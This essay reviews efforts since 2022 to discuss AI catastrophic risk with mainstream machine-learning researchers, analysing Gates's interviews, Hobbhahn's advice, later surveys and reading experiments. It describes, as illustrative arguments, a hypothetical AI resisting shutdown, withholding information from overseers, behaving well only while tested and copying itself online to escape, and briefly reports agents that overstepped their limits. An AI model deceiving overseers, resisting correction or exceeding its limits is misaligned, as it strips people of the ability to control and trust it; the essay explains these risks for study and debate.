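# Talking to mainstream machine-learning researchers about AI risk: what was tried, what worked and what is disputed

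## The 2022 conversations and how they were conducted

Since 2022, people worried about catastrophic risk from advanced artificial intelligence have tried to discuss it with mainstream machine-learning (ML) researchers through interviews, calls, talks, posters and reading lists. Mainstream researchers here are those who work in a university or a company but don't belong to the AI safety community, the loose network of academics, non-profits and company teams that works on preventing such a catastrophe. The two main records of these conversations date from 2022. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, conducted a set of 97 interviews. Marius Hobbhahn, then a PhD student in Tübingen, Germany, wrote *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022), based on several years of talks and chats.

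### The ideas under discussion

Gates and Hobbhahn were both trying to explain the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting a highly capable AI system to pursue what its designers intend. Gates (2022), in a talk at Stanford that June, illustrated it with a boat-racing video game called CoastRunners. The program's designers wanted it to win races but rewarded it for scoring points. It found a corner of the course where bonus items kept reappearing and circled there collecting them, which earned more points than racing did. Human values are much harder to write down than the aim of a boat race, and they vary between people, cultures and periods, so Gates expects the problem to grow as systems become more general.

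The boat's designers can notice the fault and change the reward. This remedy might fail with a far more capable system because of instrumental incentives. A system with almost any goal has reasons to avoid shutdown or restriction, because either would stop it from reaching that goal. Gates borrowed an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot's only task is to fetch coffee. The robot cannot do this once it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on even though nobody gave it a survival drive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom adds that acquiring resources and improving itself would also help a system with nearly any goal. If a system is clever enough to act on such incentives, it may resist correction, and its developers may have only one chance to get its goals right.

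The argument then leads to existential risk (x-risk), the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. A system that can reason at least as well as people, act through the internet and acquire money and computing power might come to treat humans as obstacles, even without malice. Misuse, a separate worry, is harm from people using AI badly, for instance to build a surveillance state, rather than from a system pursuing goals that nobody intended.

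### Why anyone wanted these conversations

At the beginning of 2022, most of a year before ChatGPT was released, very few people worked on AI safety. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) puts the field in 2022 at about 300 full-time equivalents in technical research and 100 in non-technical work such as policy. These figures are rough because each organisation's headcount was estimated from staff pages, LinkedIn and published output. One reader argued from the pattern of past revisions that the newest total could be 50 to 100 per cent too low. Even if the 2022 figure were doubled, the field would still be much smaller than mainstream machine learning. For the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts wrote to about 4,270 people who had published in a single year at NeurIPS or ICML, which with ICLR are the three leading machine-learning conferences, and these were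 only some of the people who had published there that year.

Gates was concerned less about the alignment community's size than about its growth, which was slower than that of capabilities research, the work of making AI systems more able rather than safer. Many capabilities researchers had not encountered the arguments for concern. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, 76% of Gates's interviewees had heard of "AI safety" in some capacity but only 41% had heard of AI alignment, and Gates warned that those who knew the term could not necessarily define it. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, which explicitly aim to build general AI, tended to know of alignment. Gates was not surprised that people in start-ups or applied work often didn't.

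### Gates's interviews

Gates held the interviews over Zoom between 2 February and 4 March 2022, and each took 40 to 60 minutes. Of the 97 interviewees, 92 came from the NeurIPS and ICML 2021 author lists. The other five were recommended and were generally more senior. Gates (2022) notes in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* that these five had thought about alignment an unusual amount. The interviews were administered as two projects, with 86 conducted under university ethics review and 11 in a separate batch. The batch of 11 consisted of the five recommended researchers and six conference authors, all of whom were paid more and agreed beforehand that Gates could publish anonymised transcripts.

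The conference authors first heard of the study through a cold email, written in the usual style of an academic survey, that offered payment for their time. It introduced Gates as someone studying how active AI researchers perceive AI and the future of the field, and it gave sample questions, including one about the largest benefits and risks of AI. It did not mention AI safety or risks from advanced AI, because Gates did not want to attract mainly people who already cared about them. The participants were still self-selected. Gates recalled, without checking, that the response rate was usually below 5%, and thought the people who replied were disproportionately those who were friendly and sociable, had time to spare, or wanted the money. The project's website calls the 92 participants "randomly selected", but that can only describe who was invited, since most of those invited did not reply.

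The conversations started broadly. Gates asked what the researcher was most excited and most worried about in AI, and then what the world would look like in fifty years or more, which most of them had never considered. Three core questions followed:

- Will we ever get AGI (artificial general intelligence), and if so when? Gates used the term loosely, for AI able to do all current human jobs.
- What do you think of the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous?
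- What do you think of the argument that such systems will have an incentive to prevent their own shutdown, and that this is dangerous?

If there was time, Gates then asked about policy and about what colleagues and the public believe. Gates also asked some researchers whether they would work on alignment and, mostly in the later interviews, whether the conversation had changed their minds. Some interviews did not reach the third core question because the first two took up the hour.

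In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates describes the core of the interviews as presenting some arguments for concern, then discussing what the researcher thought and why. Before asking about AGI, Gates briefly argued that it might be developed. A decade of deep learning had led to GPT-3, a language model that could translate and write some code, money, talent and better hardware were still pouring in, and general systems might come from more of the same or from some new paradigm. Gates presented the two risk arguments with a story about an AI chief executive, and often argued back when researchers objected. Gates told people who thought machines couldn't be creative that evolution had produced humans, and that human engineers are in many ways more efficient than evolution. When people wanted to talk about consciousness, Gates tried to change the subject, believing that the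 danger does not depend on it.

Gates compares the interviews to therapy, because the relationship between the two people affects openness to discussion, whatever the quality of the arguments. Gates says it probably helped that they came across as friendly, knew the AI and safety arguments decently well, held a Stanford post and had done some AI work at Berkeley. An interviewer with a different manner or a weaker affiliation might have got different answers to the same questions.

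The AI Impacts survey went to researchers who had published at the same two conferences. It ran in the summer of 2022 and got 738 responses, some of them partial, a response rate of 17%. Respondents saw fixed wording and fixed answer options, including a precise definition of human-level AI (unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers), so their answers can be compared with one another and with those from an earlier survey in 2016. Gates gave up most or all of this comparability, but learned why people held their views and how they replied when someone disagreed.

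Russia invaded Ukraine during the interview period, and several researchers brought it up. Gates thinks the war may have made them more inclined to see the world as unstable. The interviews came before a run of striking AI results in April and May 2022, including the image generator DALL-E 2 and Gato, a single DeepMind network that could play Atari games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm. A researcher who thought in February that general AI was far off might have answered differently in June.

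### Who the interviewees were

The participants were mostly men (90%) and mostly young, with a median age of about 30, estimated from the year each person finished a first degree. Fifty-seven worked in the United States, nine in Canada and seven in the United Kingdom. Only four worked in China, although eleven had studied there as undergraduates. About two-thirds worked only in academia and about a fifth only in industry. The largest group was PhD students, with 38, and there were ten assistant professors, two associate professors and three full professors. Leaving out one extreme value, the median h-index, a rough measure of a researcher's published influence, was 8, which means eight papers with at least eight citations each. Most participants were early in their research careers, but some were established, with h-indices of up to 87.

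Gates thought the participants looked much as one would expect given who works in the field, and did not present them as representative of the world. Three were already doing alignment research, so they were not strictly outsiders to AI safety.

In May 2022 Gates released the first 11 transcripts and said the other 86 would stay private. In late July, however, Gates emailed those 86 people to ask for permission to publish their transcripts and whether the interview had had any lasting effect. Of the 82 who replied, 72 agreed to publication, which brought the public collection to 83 anonymised transcripts. Two researchers, Michael Littman and David Duvenaud, later let Gates publish theirs under their own names. The answers about lasting effects are the main evidence on what the conversations achieved.

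### Two weaknesses in the data

Gates and their collaborators acknowledge that not every researcher was asked every question. Some questions were added to the script late, and Gates deliberately skipped others when the researcher seemed uninterested or frustrated, or had already rejected the arguments. Only 55 of the 97 researchers have a recorded answer on whether they would work on alignment, and 58 on whether they had changed their mind. The answer on working on alignment is missing for 78% of those who rejected the argument about instrumental incentives, compared with 25% of those who accepted it. Percentages based only on the people who answered will therefore tend to be too favourable to outreach.

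The second problem is the tagging. Zi Cheng (Sam) Huang labelled most of the transcripts with short tags for common responses so that they could be counted, and Gates helped and made occasional corrections. The tagging was not blind, and Gates did not check all of it. The collaborators call it "somewhat haphazard". One coding rule also tilts the results towards acceptance, because most of the analysis counts a researcher who called an argument valid at any point as having accepted it, whatever else they said. Of the 55 people counted as accepting the argument about the alignment problem, at least 18 had also called it invalid at some point.

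Breakdowns by subfield are even weaker because some groups have fewer than ten members. Gates spent more than 40 hours on these comparisons and concluded that the ones by field "should not be trusted". The overall counts seem usable as rough estimates. Most of the transcripts are public, so sceptical readers can tag them again themselves.

### Hobbhahn's conversations

Nothing comparable exists for Hobbhahn's conversations, which took place during his master's degree and the first part of his PhD. He says he spoke with 100 to 200 academics, depending on what counts as a conversation. That range includes brief chats, long discussions, group meetings and invited talks. Most of the people were PhD students, but in Tübingen he also spoke with bachelor's and master's students and some postdocs and professors. He gave an introductory talk in his own lab and another to the ELLIS community, a European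 machine-learning network. He also helped to found a reading group in Tübingen, which he and the other organisers later closed because sending people to online groups was more efficient.

Many of Hobbhahn's contacts came through a poster titled "AI safety introduction - questions welcome", which he and Nikos Bosse put together in about an hour. They presented it at the ELLIS doctoral symposium, with roughly 150 PhD students attending, and at a bootcamp of the IMPRS-IS doctoral programme, with roughly 200. People who stopped at the poster had already read the words "AI safety", whereas Gates's interviewees did not know from the invitation that the talk would turn to catastrophic risk. Hobbhahn's impression that academics are more open to the subject than he had expected may therefore partly reflect who chose to come to the poster.

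Hobbhahn had no funding, script or standard set of questions for the conversations, and his post gives no tally of responses. His approach changed from trying to convince people to explaining why some people are worried. He found the conversations easier in 2022 than three years earlier, but he cannot separate the possible reasons: AI had improved, his pitch may have improved, he had become more senior, or he had lowered his standards. His evidence is thinnest on senior academics. He reports that postdocs and professors were the most dismissive, but he bases this on a handful of conversations. When a reader asked what distinguished the senior people who took him seriously, he replied that his sample was too small for general inferences.

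The post is best read as a practitioner's recollection. He tried many openings on many people, so it can suggest which ones tend to go well, but not how often they do or whether another speaker would have had the same reception. Gates's semi-structured study shows how many of 97 mostly junior researchers voiced a given objection and what they meant by it. It can't be used to estimate what share of the whole field would agree, and it had no comparison group to separate the effect of the arguments from that of an hour with a sympathetic interviewer. He and Gates both wanted the people they spoke with to take the risk seriously, and each judged how their own conversations had gone.

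## The arguments put to researchers and the objections they raised

Gates argued that general AI will come at some point, that it will not do exactly what its designers intended, and that it will have reasons to stop them from correcting it. Gates illustrated the last two claims with a "CEO AI", a system that runs a company. Researchers could reject any of the three claims, so those who doubted that general AI would come raised different objections from those who expected it.

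### Whether and when AGI will come

At some point in their conversations, 73 of the 97 researchers said that AGI would come and 30 said that it would not. Nine said both. Gates's collaborators checked four of the nine and found that they estimated a date for AGI after saying it would not come, so these researchers may have changed their minds as they talked.

The 73 disagreed widely about when AGI would arrive. About 32% expected it within 50 years, 40% in 50 to 200 years and 18% later than that, while 28% gave a very wide range. (Some gave more than one answer, so the figures total more than 100%.) These dates deserve little weight because Gates defined AGI loosely, as AI able to do all current human jobs. That could mean either human-level machine intelligence or the full automation of labour. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2023 survey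 in which the median researcher gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2047, but the median date moved by more than 69 years when the question asked about the full automation of labour instead.

People who thought AGI would never come most often said that they couldn't see it arising from current progress. Others thought it would take a new paradigm, a full understanding of the brain, or a body to learn about the world through. Gates's opening pitch had already allowed for a new paradigm. Needing one would delay AGI without ruling it out, so it isn't a reason to think AGI will never come. But a researcher who thinks AGI is several paradigms away can accept the rest of the case and still see no reason to act now.

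Gates's comparison with evolution was a fair answer to those who thought human biology or creativity was special. If an undirected process produced human intelligence, it is hard to argue that engineers never could, though the comparison doesn't show how difficult the task is. Some researchers expected people to see the danger and halt the work in time. Gates doubted that anyone could stop a project with so much money and power behind it, but both positions are guesses about politics.

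### The alignment argument

In the second step, someone tells the CEO AI to maximise profit while trying not to exploit people, run out of money or cause side effects. Engineers must turn these wishes into mathematics a system can optimise, but they don't know how to do this reliably for human values and intentions. Fifty-five people called the alignment argument valid at some point, 40 never did, and two have no recorded answer. Those who agreed did so partly because they had seen similar problems in existing systems.

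Some researchers expected developers to solve the problem as part of their normal work. Gates's collaborators warn that this label covers a very mixed set of answers, but the reasoning is presumably that a company can't sell a CEO AI that ignores its instructions, so it will fix the fault. Gates found this view puzzling and replied that developers' goals and economic incentives might not lead them to a solution. This reply mostly restates the concern. Commercial pressure does push companies to fix faults that customers notice, so Gates needed a reason to expect serious faults that nobody notices in time, and only the third step supplies one.

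Several researchers said that developers would test a system before releasing it, catch the problems and add safeguards. Gates intended the argument about instrumental incentives to answer this objection. If a system has a reason to avoid correction, it also has a reason to behave well while people are checking it, so a good test result is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. This reply works only if one accepts the argument about incentives.

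Another common response was that humans have alignment problems too. People disagree with one another and with their employers, and society copes. Gates gave three reasons to think AI is different:

- Most people have little power compared with what Gates imagines a general AI would have.
- Humans share a biology and much of their culture, whereas an AI's values could be far stranger.
- Humans build the AI, and so have a chance to choose its values.

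The points about power and strangeness answer the objection, because they explain why misaligned AI could do more damage than misaligned people. The remaining point is a reason to work on alignment, but it doesn't show how dangerous misalignment would be. A researcher can also fairly reply that an AI CEO need not be more powerful than a human one, who answers to a board and the courts.

One of the better objections was that alignment doesn't need to be perfect, and Gates reported no reply to it. The argument as Gates worded it combines two claims, that the system will miss its designers' exact intention and that this is dangerous. A CEO AI that slightly overvalues market share fits the first claim without being a catastrophe. To show that a small miss would lead to disaster, one has to show that the system would pursue its slightly wrong goal very hard and that nobody could adjust it afterwards.

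### The argument from instrumental incentives

In the third step, the CEO AI notices that its plans are failing because people keep shutting it down. If it needs human approval for its plans and the humans want a one-page memo, it can make approval more likely by leaving out some of the information. It hides information because this helps it reach its goal, not because anyone gave it a wish to survive.

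Fifty-five researchers accepted this argument at some point, 36 never did, and six have no recorded answer. At least 15 of the 55 also called it invalid at another point. Among researchers with a recorded answer, 60% accepted this argument and 58% accepted the alignment argument. Yet in June 2022, before the analysis was finished, Gates told a Stanford audience that researchers had been much less agreeable about this argument than about alignment. Gates may have been remembering how hard people argued, which the final counts don't measure because they include anyone who ever agreed.

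The two most common objections were that designers would not write an objective that creates such incentives, and that humans or other AI systems would oversee the machine. Russell's coffee robot is a reasonable answer to the first, because it shows that leaving survival out of the objective is not enough to prevent them. But the example assumes a system that plans ahead towards a fixed goal. Some researchers told Gates that reward functions don't work this way, and a story about a robot can't show that a trained neural network would plan like that. Gates allowed for this in the talk, saying that the incentives might arise if a system is "sufficiently agent-like". Much of the technical disagreement is about whether AI systems would meet that condition.

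Gates agreed that some form of oversight seems essential but thought it harder than putting a person in charge of watching the AI's decisions, since an AI that reasons better than its overseer could deceive them. The memo illustrates this well, because the managers see only what the system chooses to show them. But many researchers had in mind one AI monitoring another, and the reply doesn't address that, because the monitor could be as capable as the system it watches. Answering them would require arguing that the monitor is also untrustworthy or that the two AIs would cooperate with each other.

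Other researchers said that people could physically stop the machine. Gates replied that a system with human-level reasoning might foresee this and try to prevent it, for instance by copying itself to the internet. This shows that an off switch is no guarantee, but not that escape would be easy, since that depends on security and on where such a large program could run. A few researchers proposed not telling the AI that it can be shut down. Gates thought any system competent enough to act in the world would work this out, and that seems right.

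Gates conceded the most to people who said that failures are hard to predict until the technology is closer. Gates agreed that someone worrying about alignment in the 1950s, without knowing about deep learning, could hardly have made much progress, and said that if AGI were 300 years away, it would probably make sense to wait. Gates favoured work now because AGI might come in 10, 20 or 40 years, so this disagreement is about when AGI will arrive. Gates also agreed that the AI systems of the time showed nothing like these incentives, and explained that the systems could not yet reason well enough or act in complex enough settings. This implied that more capable systems would have the incentives, which in 2022 was a prediction that a sceptic had no particular reason to accept.

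### Misuse and other priorities

Seventeen researchers said that misuse was a bigger problem than misalignment, and 11 said that AGI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks, such as nuclear war. Hobbhahn also found that people were more concerned about misuse in most of his conversations. A government using AI to build a surveillance state seemed much more plausible to them than an AI system with unintended goals, although after some discussion they usually agreed that the idea of unintended goals was less crazy than it had first sounded.

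The objection that misuse is more pressing than misalignment is about priorities, so showing that misalignment is possible does not answer it. A researcher can accept all three of Gates's steps and still think misuse is more likely or will come sooner. A reply would have to compare how likely and how severe the two harms are, and how much an extra researcher could do about each. Gates argued for attending to misalignment partly because it was neglected relative to risks from narrower AI systems, but neglect bears only on how much an extra researcher could do.

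*AI Safety Arguments* (Trötzmüller, 2023) later presented the replies in writing, as an interactive guide in which readers choose an objection and see a counterargument. Most of the counterarguments come from Gates's interviews. Trötzmüller thought parts of the argumentation could be more rigorous, and he and Gates wondered whether answering each objection with a lot of opposing text would make some readers more resistant. Readers also can't ask follow-up questions, which matters when a reply depends on an assumption they may not share.

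### Who was sympathetic

Researchers who accepted the two risk arguments nearly always expected AGI, but many who expected AGI rejected at least one of the arguments. Nobody who said only that AGI would never come expressed an interest in alignment research. This makes sense, since the arguments are about a machine they don't expect to exist.

Gates also found more sympathy among researchers at better-ranked universities. Sympathy here means accepting both the alignment argument and the argument about instrumental incentives, as 44% of the academics with answers to both did. The correlation with university rank was −0.37 across 67 people (Spearman's rho, which compares rank orders and runs from −1 to 1), and it is negative because the best university has the lowest rank number. The relationship is moderate at most, with university rank accounting for about 14% of the variation in the ordering.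 The uncorrected p-value was 0.002, which would remain significant after a standard correction for up to 25 comparisons. But Gates looked through dozens of graphs and correlations, so chance remains a possible explanation.

Researchers who accepted both arguments had a higher average h-index too. A few very well-cited people can raise an average like this, and the five recommended researchers may have done so here. Age and sector made little difference in the interviews, but in the AI Impacts survey from the same year, people early in their careers and people in industry were somewhat more worried.

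Researchers in inference, reinforcement learning and near-term safety (which includes privacy, fairness and robustness) tended to be more sympathetic, and those in computer vision less so. These comparisons are fragile because they depend on how researchers were assigned to subfields. In the deep-learning group, 55% rejected the alignment argument when the label was based on what people said in the interview, but 35% did when it was based on their websites and Google Scholar profiles.

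Hobbhahn's impression that postdocs and professors were the most dismissive is compatible with the h-index result. A high h-index does not necessarily mean seniority, and neither does being at a top-ranked university, where a researcher may be a PhD student. Gates interviewed only three full professors, all of whom had agreed to talk about the future of AI for up to an hour, and counted anyone who accepted an argument at any point. Hobbhahn was describing how quickly people dismissed the subject, often in much shorter conversations. He was also a student talking to his seniors, and he suggests that this imbalance may have mattered, along with their investment in their own fields and their experience of earlier AI hype. Gates partly agreed with him, writing in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* that older, established people have more developed pictures of the world and need more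 dialogue before they change their minds.

The two agree on what made the difference. Hobbhahn thought senior academics who expected AI to be transformative in the near term were much more likely to take safety seriously than those who saw it as another hype cycle.

### Surveys since 2022

AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers. Of these, 1,321 estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2% (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026), so a minority must have given much higher figures. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

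Critics object that such questions suggest to respondents the idea they are meant to measure. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), was among the roughly 20,000 people AI Impacts invited to take its survey. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that he declined after reading the questions, many of which he thought took an "AI-doomer" perspective.

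For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London wrote to 99,516 authors of AI papers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and only 3.4% of respondents named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by other misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). One respondent was worried about people using much stupider AI for their own benefit, not about superintelligent AI going rogue. Several of Gates's interviewees had said much the same two years earlier.

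O'Donovan and colleagues treat the 3% as a corrective to the AI safety community's focus on long-term, speculative risks. The figure is good evidence about priorities, and it suggests that few researchers think of extinction first when unprompted. It doesn't measure how many think the risk is real, because the question allowed only one worry. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may well worry more about misinformation, which is already happening, and so would not be counted in the 3%. Related concerns were also counted separately, with 4.0% naming alignment and control, 2.0% advanced AI and 1.0% human disempowerment. Together with existential risk these come to at most 10.4%, and probably somewhat less, since the team could give one answer several labels.

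The survey also supports Gates's finding about AGI, with a sample more than forty times as large. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry and 2% named hype. Among those who did not, 1% named existential risk or alignment and 10% named hype.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a newer survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. Researchers could want this because of misuse or job losses as well as misalignment, so the figure doesn't measure how many accept Gates's arguments.

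### How later AI progress affects the objections

The objection that current systems show nothing like this has weakened most since 2022. In August 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, published an investigation of OpenAI agents that had acted outside the limits set for them. In 2022 Gates could answer this objection only with a prediction, but both sides can now examine how working systems behave. The case does not settle the argument about instrumental incentives, because overstepping limits is different from resisting shutdown. The view that current methods lead nowhere near AGI has also weakened as systems have become more capable, though many researchers have held it. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 AAAI members in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The same progress weakens the argument for waiting until the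 technology is closer. The objections that misuse is worse and that alignment need not be perfect are largely unaffected, because neither depended on AI staying weak.

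## Technical problems first or catastrophe first

Gates started with broad questions about AI and led up to the dangers of AGI. Hobbhahn came to prefer starting with a technical problem, such as how to keep control of a powerful system, and found it easier not to mention existential risk unless the other person asked.

### Hobbhahn's advice

People took Hobbhahn less seriously when he started conversations with existential risk. Some thought he wanted attention, and others suspected a "Pascal's mugging", in which someone uses a tiny chance of an enormous harm to pressure you into acting. He finds this reaction understandable in people who don't know how AI could cause such a disaster. He is similarly sceptical of claims that overuse of fertiliser will lead to human extinction, mostly because he can't think of a detailed mechanism.

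A technical opening starts closer to what ML researchers already believe. In *Marius’ alignment pitch*, a write-up of what he usually told academics, Hobbhahn makes five claims:

- Models tend to improve with more data, more computing power and greater size.
- Powerful deep-learning systems could become uncontrollable.
- Researchers mostly don't understand how neural networks make decisions.
- Any sufficiently powerful tool calls for great caution.
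- Academic, commercial and political incentives discourage that caution.

People who worked on neural networks agreed when Hobbhahn called the networks black boxes, and most people accepted his claim about scale with some caveats. His claim about control is less likely to persuade. He says "uncontrollability" because "alignment" raises vague questions, such as whose values a system should follow, but his argument for it relies on instrumental incentives, and many of Gates's interviewees did not accept that argument. He usually says only that there are technical arguments and offers to go into detail. Opening with technical problems therefore postpones the disputed step. That may still help, since someone who has just agreed that these systems are black boxes has a reason to hear what might go wrong.

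Hobbhahn stopped trying to convince people, partly because hardly anyone changes their life after one talk, so most conversations felt like failures. Trying to convince people also made him less willing to engage with criticism, and he thinks it can make listeners feel they are being sold a fake Gucci bag. He now tells people where safety researchers disagree or don't know the answer, and lets them keep their objections even if their reasons are poor. He warns against dismissing a criticism because it has an obvious answer, since the other person may have been thinking about the subject for only five minutes.

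Once people accepted that there was a problem, many asked what they could do. Hobbhahn tried to suggest ways into alignment that built on their current research. He suggested reward design to people in reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and error from a reward, and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, to people who worked on those networks. He thinks it is unreasonable to tell PhD students to drop their projects for alignment, because they need publications to stay in academia. He also advises sending papers, even if they are only preprints, because PhD students and postdocs tend not to take blog posts seriously.

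The need to publish is probably a smaller obstacle now, at least for some topics. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025, 97.1% of them at venues for machine learning and language processing. Of these papers, 761 are on interpretability and only 28 in total are on control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations, and biological risks, although a count by venue misses work that companies publish themselves. A researcher who chooses the topics that are easiest to publish may therefore do work that isn't closely related to the catastrophic risks that worried Hobbhahn.

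### Unfamiliar terms

Hobbhahn often found that people took "AI safety" to mean fairness, self-driving cars or medical AI. He accepts that a very wide definition of the field includes these, but he meant a narrower one centred on alignment. He could usually clear up the confusion quickly.

Speakers also can't assume that researchers know the term "AGI". At NeurIPS in 2024, Leo Gao walked around the conference hall asking people what the letters stand for (*My hobby*, 2026). Of the 38 who answered, 24 knew (63%). If they were a random sample, the true share of attendees could be about 47% to 77%. Some people may know the idea but not the letters, though Gao thought those who failed seemed confused rather than dismissive. Gao asked 115 people at NeurIPS in 2025 but gives no percentage. Landymore, drawing on Alex Reisner's report for The Atlantic from the 2025 conference, writes in *Fear and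 Loathing* that AI doom was clearly on many scientists' minds. Both accounts could be accurate, because NeurIPS has thousands of attendees. It makes sense to ask people what they have heard before explaining anything.

Some researchers know the term "AGI" and object to it. In an ICML position paper, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that focusing on AGI undermines the field's ability to choose effective goals. A pitch to such researchers that starts with AGI may turn into an argument about the word.

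### Which readings researchers liked

In December 2022 Gates and Collin Burns published a small pilot study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, in which about 28 researchers with papers at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR in 2021 read or watched eight introductions to AI safety. They rated each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Everyone got the items in the same order, with the authors' names on them. They started with short pieces by Stuart Russell and the language researcher Sam Bowman, then blog posts by the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt. The remaining items were, in order, a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, an essay by Ajeya Cotra, an overview of alignment research by Paul Christiano, Gates's talk about the interviews, and John Schulman's piece on frequent arguments about alignment.

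Steinhardt's posts came first on all three questions. In the combined ranking, Gates and Bowman came next, then Schulman and Russell, with Cotra and Carlsmith last. In written comments, participants asked for empirical evidence and the views of AI researchers. They disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear or existential risk. Gates and Burns think highly of the Cotra and Carlsmith pieces, but concluded that what appeals to people already worried about AI may not work for ML researchers.

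Most of this agrees with Hobbhahn's impressions, but two details fit less well. He advises against sending blog posts, yet Steinhardt's series of blog posts ranked first. Steinhardt's standing in the field may have mattered more than the format. Gates and Burns were also paying people to read, whereas a busy professor may never open a stranger's link. Hobbhahn also reports that Cotra's account of how deep learning could go wrong usually worked well in conversation, although Cotra's essay ranked second to last. A speaker can shorten an argument and answer questions about it, which may explain the difference.

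The ranking is imprecise. On the question about liking, Steinhardt's mean was 5.7 and Gates's was 5.4, each with a standard error of 0.2. The gap of 0.3 is barely larger than its standard error of about 0.28 (√(0.2² + 0.2²)). A reader of the study calculated a p-value of 0.29, which means that a gap at least this large would appear about 29% of the time if researchers liked the two equally.

That calculation treats the scores as coming from two separate groups, but the same people rated both items. If people who liked one also tended to like the other, the evidence for a difference is somewhat stronger. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of scores, the p-value would be about 0.14, and it would fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 only if the correlation exceeded roughly 0.7. Gates agreed that the means were too close to separate. The gap between the top and bottom of the list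 is probably more reliable than the gap between any two neighbouring items. But the fixed order may have affected even that gap, because Carlsmith's talk came straight after Steinhardt's posts and may have suffered by comparison.

### Whether liking a text matters

Several readers of the study questioned what the ratings measured. Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk. One critic pointed out that an article unrelated to AI risk could have been rated highest. Another guessed that a typical researcher would read Steinhardt and carry on as before, but would at least learn from Gates's talk that alignment is a real subfield and why some people fear a catastrophe. These critics wanted to know how much each text had changed people's minds, and they seem right that this was missing. The ratings can help someone choose a text that won't put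 a researcher off, but they don't show which text is most persuasive.

Another critic suspected that the scores reflected the authors' status, and suggested showing people the same texts under different names. Gates thought status probably mattered but lacked the money and the access to researchers to run this test. Status can't be the whole explanation, because Gates's own talk had done well even though Gates was not an AI researcher. The effects of status and content are hard to separate here, because Carlsmith is a philosopher and gave a philosophical talk.

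The sharpest disagreement was about honesty. A defender of gentle introductions argued that if a text gets researchers thinking about related topics, they may be more receptive to arguments about existential risk months later, or even arrive at them on their own. A critic found this frightening, because choosing arguments for their appeal works just as well for false conclusions as for true ones. The defender answered that nobody should say anything untrue, and that he would welcome the same treatment from someone who thought AI posed no existential risk. He thought that suggesting a topic leaves people freer to decide the speaker is wrong than pushing them towards a conclusion does.

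This answer is reasonable if the speaker is open about where the argument leads. Hobbhahn is only partly open about this. He discusses existential risk when people ask, but a researcher who doesn't know that the speaker fears extinction has little reason to ask.

Another criticism was that the study assumed the arguments were correct and only their presentation needed fixing. Gates replied that the interviews had explored why researchers disagreed, and added that people with different goals might rationally keep working on AI even if the risk were high. Different goals explain why a researcher who accepts the arguments might not change jobs, but not why so many reject them.

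### An experiment on changing minds

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came closer to measuring persuasion. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people and got 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academic researchers, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety. They rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", then read a short passage and rated the statements again. Survey software picked one of four passages at random for each person:

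- an excerpt from Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine", which was also among the readings in the Gates and Burns study
- Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an older warning that is mostly about other technologies
- a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"
- a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which mentions neither AGI nor existential risk and served as the baseline

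Respondents became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was not statistically significant, and neither were the differences between passages. They found Russell's excerpt the most plausible, but it did not change their beliefs measurably more than the other passages did. This partly supports the critics of the earlier study, since people can approve of a text without changing their minds.

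Field takes the small shifts as evidence that experts hold settled worldviews, in which AI is either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. The sample is too small to show this. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage. Comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.85 standard deviations, which is a large effect to expect from less than five minutes of reading. Respondents may also have repeated their earlier ratings to seem consistent. The results don't rule out a modest effect of framing, and there was no follow-up to check whether any change lasted.

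Respondents' comments on the readings suggest that a technical opening also has risks. One complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", as Hobbhahn would predict. But others objected to extending a trend line into the future, and Hobbhahn usually starts his pitch with a graph of how models improve with scale.

Field also suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the safety literature. In the detailed results, 21% of experts knew "instrumental convergence", the technical name for the idea behind the argument about instrumental incentives, well or fairly well. About 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. At least 37% had therefore heard of it, although the abstract gives that figure as only 21%.

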